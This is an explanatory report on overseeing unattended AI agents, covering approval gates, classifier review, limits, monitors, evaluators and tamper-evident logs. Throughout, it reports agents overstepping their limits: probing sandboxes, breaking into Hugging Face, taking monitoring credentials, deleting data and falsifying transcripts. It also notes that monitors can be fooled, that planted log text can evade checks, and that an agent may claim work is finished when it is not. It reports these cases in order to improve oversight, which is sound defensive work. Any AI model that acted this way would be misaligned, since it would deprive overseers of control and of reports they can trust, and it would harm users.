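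An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. But that is less likely to explain the decline during the session, which is what one would expect if frequent requests train people to click "approve".

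Many users avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Experienced users in Anthropic's earlier study also approved fewer actions by hand. They interrupted the agent more often, but that doesn't help when nobody is watching.

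### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The company made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits within the project folder.
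2. For everything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to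 overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode had allowed, so blocking those as well would have raised the total to just 943. This is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every routine command.

The comparison is less informative about careful reviewers. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

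Auto mode also asks the user to take over after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the program is running without a screen, it ends the run instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls on average. A typical session is far shorter, but a run lasting several days might not be. Pausing at a durable approval gate would be better than ending the run, because the work could continue once someone had reviewed it.

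### Asking only about costly or irreversible actions

One compromise is to let routine actions through and ask a person only about those that are expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic's study of agent use estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues counted roughly 100 calls per session in their own work, so at that rate a person would get about one request per session instead of 100. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different users and Claude made the classifications, but a person could reasonably read that few requests.

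Some jobs differ greatly from the average. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply, so requiring approval for each one would bring back the original problem. The harness could instead collect 50 replies for one review, or let the agent send standard answers and hold only replies that promise a refund.

The compromise also depends on recognising the serious actions, which would have been difficult in the PocketOS case, and on labelling tools correctly. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked tools that change things as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97% of their security tests. Tools with an obvious effect, such as paying or publishing, are easy to gate by name. For general tools that can run any command, a harness needs both a classifier and narrow credentials, which limit what a command can do if the classifier misses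 it.

Small actions can also add up. An agent with a $500 approval threshold could place twenty $400 orders without asking anyone. A limit on the total prevents this and works well alongside approval of a whole plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that asks a scientist to approve a campaign of experiments once. The request lists the samples the agent may use, its objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. Once the scientist approves, the harness checks every experiment against these limits without asking again. If the scientist refuses, nothing runs and the agent can revise the plan.

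For unattended work, this arrangement has a practical advantage over approving actions one at a time because the scientist decides before leaving, while there is still time to read and ask questions. It suits experiments that the scientist can specify in advance. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault can't list its steps beforehand, but its user can still set a budget, name the systems it may touch and require approval for anything beyond those limits.

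Some requests will still arrive at night, but an agent often doesn't need to ask if its action can be undone. If the mailbox agent can only move emails to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, it doesn't have to wake anyone before tidying up. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does the same for databases. The user still has to check what was deleted before the time runs out, but can wait until morning.

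## What can watch an agent when no person is there?

When nobody is watching an agent, a stop control is useful only if something notices the problem and alerts a person who can use it. This is the job of a monitor, a program that checks an agent's activity and raises alerts or blocks actions. The simplest monitors check only that a process is still running, while the most complex use AI models to read another model's reasoning. Complex monitors catch subtler failures, but they cost more to run and make mistakes of their own.

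### Heartbeats and signs of progress

A heartbeat is a signal that a process sends at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute. If the signals stop, a separate program alerts someone or starts a replacement. Heartbeats use almost no computing resources and reveal crashes, lost connections and machines that have shut down. The program that receives them also needs a copy of the schedule to detect a nightly run that never starts, since that run never sends a first signal.

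A healthy heartbeat doesn't mean that the agent is making progress. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, when a dialog box stopped responding. Although the agent recognised the problem and its process kept running, it returned to the same dialog for more than 400 steps without collecting the rest of the evidence it needed.

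A heartbeat should therefore report completed work, such as how many tests pass or how many suppliers have sent quotes, and when that number last changed. The harness should count these things itself rather than rely on the agent's report. Developers usually have to build this themselves. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined the source code of five runtimes used in voice, home automation and coding products, and found none that made the model report its progress before continuing.

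Some signs of a stuck agent are easy to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests looking for three identical outputs in a row, a recurring error, or a measure, such as the share of tests passing, that has stopped improving. It is harder to know what to do when an agent is merely quiet.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, uses two counters to monitor runs. One counts turns that exactly repeat the previous turn's text and tool calls and change nothing lasting. The harness gives a warning after three of these and ends the run after six. The other counts all consecutive turns that change nothing lasting. It never ends the run, because an agent may spend many turns reading or waiting for a long computation, and a limit would end the runs doing the most resource-intensive work.

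Exact matching misses an agent that rewords the same failed idea each time. *The cognitive companion* (2026) criticises agent frameworks in general for missing this kind of repetition. LangGraph only counts steps, with a default limit of 25, and OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, uses fixed rules to recognise five patterns of stagnation. Neither checks whether the agent is repeating the same reasoning.

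When an agent has been silent for a long time, the harness should usually alert a person and let the run continue. How long it waits before doing so should depend on the job. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a scheduler that restarts a session once it has been inactive for longer than its normal period. That works for an agent that should act every few hours. For the purchasing agent, which may wait three weeks for bearings, the harness should record what the agent is waiting for and when it is due. The harness can then treat silence as normal until the delivery date and call someone if it continues the day after.

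### Limits on time, money and retries

A limit on time, money or steps works without any understanding of what the agent is doing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 20–50 steps as a typical cap. That would be too low for many coding sessions, which averaged about 100 tool calls in the logs that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected. A better method is to set the limit somewhat above the length of successful runs of the same job.

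Most frameworks offer such limits, but developers leave them out, set them too high to matter, or put them outside the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches an agent's code for loops with no effective limit. In 6,549 repositories, the tool flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. The true number is probably higher, because the tool finds only loops visible in the code and can't detect an agent that repeats itself pointlessly inside a sound program.

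In one of their examples, the program calls the model again whenever the model's last reply requested a tool, and it adds each web search request to the conversation. This can get expensive because only the model can end the loop, by no longer asking for searches, and because the number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds k tokens and the harness resends the whole history each time, the model processes about kn²/2 tokens over n turns. At 1,000 tokens per turn, that is about 5 million tokens for 100 turns and about 500 million for 1,000 turns.

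Retries multiply in a similar way. The supplier may receive 27 requests if a tool tries each request three times, the agent calls the tool three times and a scheduler runs the agent three times. Each layer has a reasonable limit, but the total needs a limit too. In Ma and colleagues' harness, the agent doing the work gets 30 minutes per round, two supporting agents get five minutes each, and a run has at most 25 rounds, so it can't last much longer than 17 hours.

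Limits can prevent unsafe behavior as well as waste. OpenAI investigated which test tasks its agents discussed on the improvised message board before and during the Hugging Face break-in. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 test tasks but 93% of those discussed. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. An agent that has made no progress for hours may therefore need attention for safety as well as financial reasons.

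A limit can't stop damage that happens quickly and uses few resources, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. It can also end useful work just before the work succeeds. *Research-Native by Construction* reduces this problem by warning the model as its remaining turns run down. For an unattended run, the harness should also save the state and pause at the limit, so that someone can look at the results in the morning and grant more time.

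### Fixed rules on tool calls

A rule compares each tool call with a condition written in advance, such as a maximum order value or a list of permitted email addresses. The check takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time and can block the action, but it catches only problems the rule's author foresaw.

Rules work particularly well when each agent has a narrow job. In LongHorizon-Harness, one supporting agent checks the results and has no reason to change anything. The harness gives it inspection tools and monitors the files while it works. If any file changes, for whatever reason, the harness records a violation and doesn't accept that agent's report as evidence of completed work.

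Security tools apply similar checks to networks and accounts. OpenAI's 27 June alert came from a tool that detected a port sweep, a search for computers and services that accept connections. The alert was correct, but people still had to find out which agents were responsible and what they were trying to do. OpenAI is now adding tripwires that use deception. A tripwire can be a fake password left where an intruder might look. No legitimate job needs the password, so any attempt to use it deserves an immediate response.

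Rules are weakest where the harm depends on meaning. A rule can hold every email that contains the word "refund", but it can't distinguish an offer of a refund from a refusal. The harness needs a person or another model to make that distinction.

### Anthropic's evaluator

Anthropic built a reviewing model into a harness that makes whole applications from a short request. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the software one feature at a time, and an evaluator opens the running application in a browser and tries it as a user would. Before work starts on each feature, the generator and evaluator agree on the criteria for calling it done. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor and related features of a game-making program. If any of the evaluator's scores falls below a set threshold, the feature goes back to the generator with a detailed critique.

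The company tested the design by asking for a program that makes retro video games. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a game that worked, apart from rough physics and a wall that the tester couldn't jump over. The evaluator doesn't account for all of the improvement or the extra cost, because the planner also expanded the request into 16 features. The comparison also covers only one request.

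At first the evaluator was a poor reviewer. It would find a real fault, conclude that it didn't matter, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this the grading was reasonable, though some bugs in less accessible features still got through. Even so, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

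With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the feature-by-feature reviews and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished a build. Building a music production program this way took about 4 hours and $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record. The generator could easily have reported both features as finished.

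Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. For unattended work, how much harm a mistake could do also matters. A model that gets 99% of supplier orders right may still need a reviewer, because the remaining 1% could include a mistaken order for 50,000 bearings.

### LongHorizon-Harness

Anthropic's evaluator decides whether a piece of software is good enough. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness has a broader job, because the harness doesn't accept any subtask as complete without its evidence. Each round has four steps:

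1. A manager reads the record of the task so far and defines the next subtask, including the criteria for completing it. It has no access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out the subtask, starting with a fresh context.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the files, screens and running programs. It can read the executor's summary, but not its reasoning or the transcript of its work.
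4. The manager updates the record, and marks an item as completed only if the audit supports it. It then starts another round, asks the user a question or ends the run.

This helped with the unresponsive Wireshark dialog. The record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, so later executors went straight to that evidence. The task's score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

Ma and colleagues compared results with and without the harness on three benchmarks:

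| Tasks | Model | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench: 114 tasks that mix graphical and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0: 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0: 34 of the desktop tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench comparisons are fairer, because the same model worked through Claude Code both with and without the new harness. On OSWorld, the new harness also let agents use the command line, while the agents they were compared with could only operate the screen. All four comparisons add the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so they can't show how much the auditing contributes.

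Some results also got worse, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 12 of the 34 desktop tasks, up from 7, but it no longer fully completed three of the original seven and scored zero on two of those. Chance may explain part of these losses. Ma and colleagues suggest, from the WeaveBench results, that extra checking and repair can spoil work that was already good.

Auditing used between 19% and 38% of the harness's tokens, depending on the benchmark. Its effect on total token use varied much more. On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, Qwen's average use rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Opus, the stronger model, probably needed fewer rounds of repair, and it no longer carried a long history from one step to the next.

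The auditor is most reliable when a file, setting or screenshot can settle the question. It does less well with video, fine visual detail and tasks that have several reasonable interpretations. If the user supplies new information but the old evidence is still in the record, the auditor may accept an outdated result as correct. The tests usually used the same model for all three roles, so the auditor may have shared some of the executor's blind spots.

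*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes an evaluator for agents that run on a schedule. The evaluator runs as a separate process and checks signals from the real world. If it rejects the work, it writes a rejection that the agent must read at the start of the next cycle, so the objection survives even if the session that caused it has ended.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

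Before July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors covered most use of coding agents inside the company and many training runs, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The company has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and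 the whole sequence of events.

Several stages help because a single detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless runs. It raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. If an investigator then clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 8 of the 9 real ones, people receive 33 alerts, about a quarter of them real. These numbers are invented, but any search for rare events has this problem with false alarms.

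OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff still have to do this themselves, but in August OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page.

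According to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so they might be slower to catch something unfamiliar.

Reading a model's reasoning has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra appears to write out less of its reasoning than earlier models. If that continues, OpenAI's detectors and its checks on tool actions become more important.

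### Work that no person reviews

People can read only a tiny part of what agents do at this scale. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, an automated filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to read those alone.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to internal models and private information. The companies' automated monitors had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company could disable or fool them with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which is a good argument for monitoring an agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

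METR also concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That is only partly reassuring, since a company has to suspect something before it investigates.

### From an alert to a pause

An alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and can act on it. The people who received OpenAI's 27 June alert let the run continue. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond to an alert and who may approve a restart.

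A smaller organisation can apply the same lessons to the purchasing agent:

1. The alert states what happened, such as "three orders for the same part in ten minutes", and includes the relevant log entries and a stop control.
2. It goes to someone who may pause the agent without asking anyone else.
3. If that person doesn't respond within ten minutes, it goes to a deputy.
4. If nobody has shown within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the harness pauses the run by itself.
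5. Before anyone restarts the run, they read its earlier alerts and record why it is safe to continue.

The automatic pause can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false, because an interrupt saves the agent's work and a false alarm often does little harm. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary pause, L the loss a pause would prevent, and p the chance that the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile when p is greater than c/(c + L). If a pause costs $100 and the possible loss is $50,000, the threshold is about 0.2%, so even an alert with a 2% chance of being real easily justifies a pause. The calculation changes if the agent controls something that can't safely stop halfway, such as a database migration, so the harness needs a record of safe stopping points.

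The deadline should depend on how quickly the agent could do damage. On 19 July, a 30-minute rule would have paused OpenAI's runs at about 12:33, two hours before agents read the company's stored secrets, but the same rule would have been far too slow for PocketOS.

Reviewing models, like the Anthropic monitor that would have missed the malicious package, can break this chain by being too lenient, because a fault they let pass never becomes an alert. The best way to find such problems is to give the reviewer work with known faults, some with a convincing excuse, and count how many it approves. A team should also include good work in the test, because people will soon ignore a reviewer that flags everything. Whoever changes the reviewing model or its instructions should rerun the test.

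## What must the record contain for someone to reconstruct a run?

After an alert or a pause in an unattended run, people have to find out what happened without having seen it. Suppose a user comes back after a week and finds that the mailbox agent has deleted 400 emails, although she told it to ask before deleting. An auditor would want to know which input led to the deletions, who authorised them, which limits were in force and, after the damage was repaired, whether the recovery was complete.

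Many harnesses log the prompts they send and the tools they run. Even a complete log of this kind can leave all four questions unanswered.

| Question | What the prompts and tool calls show | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Which input led to this? | A memory note in the prompt recommended deleting promotional emails without asking | Where the note came from |
| Who authorised it? | The delete command ran | Whether the user approved it, and whether an earlier deletion had already used up that approval |
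| Which limits were in force? | The prompt didn't include "ask before deleting" | Whether the user withdrew the rule or a summary dropped it |
| Was the recovery complete? | Later prompts no longer included the discarded text | Whether the model's server still had that text in its cache |

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution means finding the step that caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used test of failure attribution built from 184 failures in multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

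Zhang and colleagues then had AI models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, and the best for naming the step was only 14.2%. A model can easily name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on logs from the benchmark's hand-built system, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%.

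Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 52.7% of the Who&When failures. Its method works out which earlier steps each step relied on, picks out suspicious ones, and traces their sources and effects. In one failure, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing the rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the error. Newer models account for part of the improvement, because the original halving method found 31.5% of the steps when Deng and colleagues ran it with the same model.

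High scores can also reflect how people labelled the failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67–96% of the time. In most of the failures studied, the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes on the step where it did so. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that demonstrably made success impossible, and on failures of that kind the rule did little better than chance. An auditor should therefore treat the step named by a failure-attribution tool as a place to start reading, since many failures have no single step that caused them.

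### What existing logs leave out

Part of the difficulty is that the logs are incomplete. Who&When contains what the agents wrote, but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs and system settings. With the full logs, their standard method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when they removed the inputs and settings. Rerunning the system from a suspicious step to test a correction raised the result to 33%. *ReCast* (2026), a later method, reached 36% and 27% on two of the three systems in that collection, so even with full logs, these methods failed to identify most of the steps.

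OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, with details such as its start time, duration and status. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested whether this kind of information is enough to diagnose an agent's failure. In each of its 216 generated runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and a later component used it to update that record. Given only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, five AI models detected nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full trace, they found the origin in 34–97% of cases, depending on the model.

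When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the decision (which reference the component had chosen), accuracy fell to zero for every model. They had designed the faults to depend on that content, so other failures may be easier to locate. Still, the result shows that a log can record that every step ran but omit the choice needed to locate the fault. Two of the five models also kept naming a single origin when the evidence fitted two equally well, even when the prompt told them to check the evidence first. Anyone who asks a model to explain a failure should check that the log supports its answer.

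### Missing approvals and times

Logs are often even less informative about authorisation. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed other researchers' recorded runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. Each of their five general rules required approval before a type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests involving attempts to hijack an agent through outside text, and 71.8% of those in STAC, another collection of attacks. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

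The false alarms arose because the logs hardly ever contained an approval. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 records in a third collection. Without approvals in the log, a check for "no deletion without approval" flags every deletion. None of the collections had real timestamps either, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "consent to export data lasts 24 hours".

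Better logging alone wouldn't have solved this for AgentDojo, because its user gives one instruction at the start and never has a chance to approve anything. In the comparison benchmark, τ-bench, agents must get a simulated customer's confirmation before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change. In many unattended runs, the user likewise gives an instruction and leaves. Adding an approval gate to such a run lets a person decide and also produces a record of the decision.

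A log can also mislead an auditor if an attacker can influence its contents. Kekatos and colleagues tried a narrower rule for bank transfers, which raised an alarm only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. A single planted line, written to look like account data, made the attacker appear to be a known payee in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. This defeated the planted line every time and didn't reduce detection. For auditing, the harness should therefore record which request produced each result, because the text of a result can misstate its source.

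Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and a label for how far to trust the source. The harness has all of these when it runs a tool, so recording them takes little extra work. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds that a useful trace should include the decisions of any guardrails, which are checks that can block an action.

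### Eight places to make a record

The twelve fields describe single events, but some failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed a design that records these moves, which they call state transfers. They divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context (including the server's cache), the session history, long-term memory, and the environment of files, programs and websites that the agent acts on. A transfer between stores can let in unchecked content, lose information in a rewrite, or restore only part of an earlier state.

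The harness makes a record at each of eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | Its source, the tool call that produced it, and labels for trust and sensitivity |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | A fingerprint of each, which control enforces each rule, and the decision to admit each memory |
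| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Which constraints and identifiers it kept or dropped, and where to find the full text |
| Memory write | The harness saves a note for later | The note's sources, its writer, its authority and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or updates notes | Which notes went in, and which ones are now out of date or revoked |
| Action | A tool changes something | The arguments, the inputs behind them, the approval and how many times it has been used |
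| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which versions of the files, conversation, memory and cache belong together, and which outside effects remain |
| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | The task, information and permissions passed down, and the result that came back |

Every record includes a timestamp, the session and step, the component that acted, the person responsible, the checks that ran, and an identifier for each piece of content that went in or came out. An auditor can use these identifiers to match the output of one record to the input of another, and so trace a sentence from the web page where the agent found it to the action it influenced.

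### How a hash chain exposes changes

The records form a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If rᵢ is the content of record i and H is the hash function, its fingerprint is:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a log has 1,000 records and someone changes record 40. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 41. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every fingerprint from record 40 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone keeps a later fingerprint where the forger can't change it. An auditor with a trusted copy of record 1,000's fingerprint can detect the forgery because the forged chain ends in a different value. The auditor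 can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has cut records off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Shah and Kathrotia cite Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such fingerprints on a public ledger.

A hash chain can't prove that a record was true when the harness made it. It also can't reveal an action the harness never logged, for example because the agent found a way around the logged tools.

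### From a web page to a forbidden action

Shah and Kathrotia use a five-step failure to show how the records fit together. Applied to the mailbox agent, it might look like this:

1. The agent reads a web guide to tidying inboxes, which contains an instruction to delete promotional emails without asking.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops the user's instruction to ask before deleting.
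3. The agent saves the page's advice in its long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the harness loads the note and the agent deletes 400 emails.
5. The harness rolls the work back, but the model's server keeps its cached calculations from the session.

A log of tool calls would show the deletions, but not how the advice got into memory. The transfer records let the auditor work backwards from the deletion. The action record shows that the agent had no approval and that the memory note was among its inputs. The record of the memory write links the note to the web page, which the harness had labelled as untrusted. The compaction record shows that "ask before deleting" was on the list of constraints before the summary and missing afterwards. The rollback record shows that the harness restored the mailbox but didn't start a new cache.

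The user can also see from this that, besides repairing the mailbox, she needs to remove the note, restore her instruction and have the server rebuild the cache.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia compared their whole design with standard OpenTelemetry spans and a log of tool calls, using the same 240 simulated runs on which they tested their check on summaries. Half the runs were harmless, and the rest each contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a dropped constraint, a reused approval or an incomplete rollback.

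| Type of record | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised and caused many false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of their own records to see which mattered most. The share of responsible steps found was 98.3% with the full record, 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, 65.0% without the approval and cache details, and 83.3% without the comparison of content before and after a rewrite.

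These results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because Shah and Kathrotia injected the faults themselves and had designed their records to capture exactly these kinds of faults. The standard spans lack the relevant fields, so they were unlikely to do well. The test shows that the parts work together, but not how many real failures the records would explain. In the film example, the agent received the correct table and misread it. Transfer records could show that the table arrived intact, which would rule out several other causes, but they wouldn't flag the misreading.

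The extra records take little time to create and little space to store. Seven of the eight kinds took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds each, and compaction records took about 82. The average record was 524 bytes, so 1,000 take up about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text, which the harness stores separately, and the model calls that check whether a summary has kept a constraint in different words. Agents that work through a screen need far more space, because 1,000 screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes.

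A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can add these records as extra spans. The standard spans cover times, component roles and tool-call numbers but, according to Shah and Kathrotia, omit trust labels, what a summary dropped, the sources of memories, how often an approval has been used and which cache belongs to which saved state. They suggest adding actions and approvals first, then source labels, then summaries and memory, and finally recovery. That order makes sense for most teams because an auditor will nearly always need to know who approved an action.

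### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands can often change any file in its working folder, including a log. It may do so without intending to hide anything, such as when it deletes old logs to free up disk space or when a rollback restores an earlier version of the log along with everything else. Agents can also alter evidence deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

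The harness should immediately send each record to a separate system, through an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. The agent's sandbox shouldn't contain the password for that account. As with progress reports, harness code, not the model, should write the records.

Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the people who run the log store won't rewrite the log. Those assumptions are reasonable for a mailbox agent but riskier for tests like OpenAI's, in which agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tools. For such tests, the log should be on a system with separate accounts and administrators.

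### The cost of reading a week of activity

METR's investigation gives an idea of how much time and money it takes to reconstruct a large incident from logs that nobody designed for the purpose. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

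Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice errors in it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model doing the analysis was also one of those involved in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its account didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

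The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording a timestamp with every action would have saved this work and added only a few bytes per action.

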